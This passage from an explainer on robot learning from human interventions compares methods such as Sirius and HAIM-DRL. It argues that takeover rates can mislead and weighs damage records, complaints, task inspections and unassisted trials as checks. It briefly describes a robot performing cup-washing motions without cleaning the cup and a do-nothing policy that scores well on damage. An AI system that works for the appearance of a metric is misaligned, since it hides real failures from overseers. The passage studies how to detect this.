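| Human-gated DAgger | 75.6% | 88.4% | 88.4% | 92.8% |
| Sirius | 70.8% | 78.8% | 37.6% | 78.8% |
| Imitating all data | 0.4% | 1.2% | 4.4% | 10.8% |

Success with Sirius fell by more than half in the third round and then recovered completely. An operator who tested a fleet's policy only at the beginning and end would have missed the drop, and the robots might have run the worst version for weeks.

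Two methods can also differ more in their takeover rates than in how well their policies perform. After 20,000 training steps, Huang and colleagues measured a takeover rate of 0.2 with HAIM-DRL and 0.3 with HACO, so the participant had less work with HAIM-DRL. The final policies completed 85 and 83 per cent of the unassisted test drives, respectively, a gap well within the variation between runs.

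### Measures that can break the tie

Gao and colleagues' survey of physical AI lists autonomy, meaning how little a robot depends on human help, separately from safety, robustness and efficiency. The takeover rate belongs under autonomy. If it halves, errors may have halved or operators may have stopped catching them. Telling which requires a measure that doesn't depend on the operator's decision to step in.

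Damage records are one option, because a broken plate can be recorded even if nobody saw it break. But most errors break nothing. If one uncaught error in 50 causes damage, 10,000 episodes would produce about 2 breakages in the case where errors halved and 12 in the case where detection halved. A small fleet might need months to see that difference. Damage records also miss near misses, and they favour a robot that does nothing, like the car with the constant takeover cost.

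Customer complaints cover some errors that cause no damage, such as a wrong item in a box. But customers have their own thresholds for complaining, and many will accept a crooked lid. A complaint may also arrive several policy updates after the error, which makes it hard to tell which version was at fault.

Task checks are usually faster. In the finished work from 200 randomly chosen episodes without a takeover, inspectors should find about 2 errors if the robot's errors have halved and 12 or 13 if detection has halved. Chance would rarely hide such a large difference. This assumes that every error shows in the finished work and that the inspectors look for the right thing. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a robot can go through all the motions of washing a cup without getting it clean, so inspectors have to examine the cup. They also need to judge the work independently of the takeover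 log. A test against labels taken from takeovers, like the one Sa and colleagues used for ValueFormer, would miss the errors that the operators missed.

Unassisted trials measure the policy most directly, and a parked car would fail them immediately because it never arrives. They are acceptable only where failure does little harm, and their starting positions may be easier than those in ordinary work. Small numbers of trials also give imprecise results. On several of Ai and colleagues' real tasks, the final policy succeeded in 23 of 25 trials, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 74 to 99 per cent. Rare failures are even harder to find this way. A policy that does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts would have about a 98 per cent chance of getting through 25 trials without doing so.
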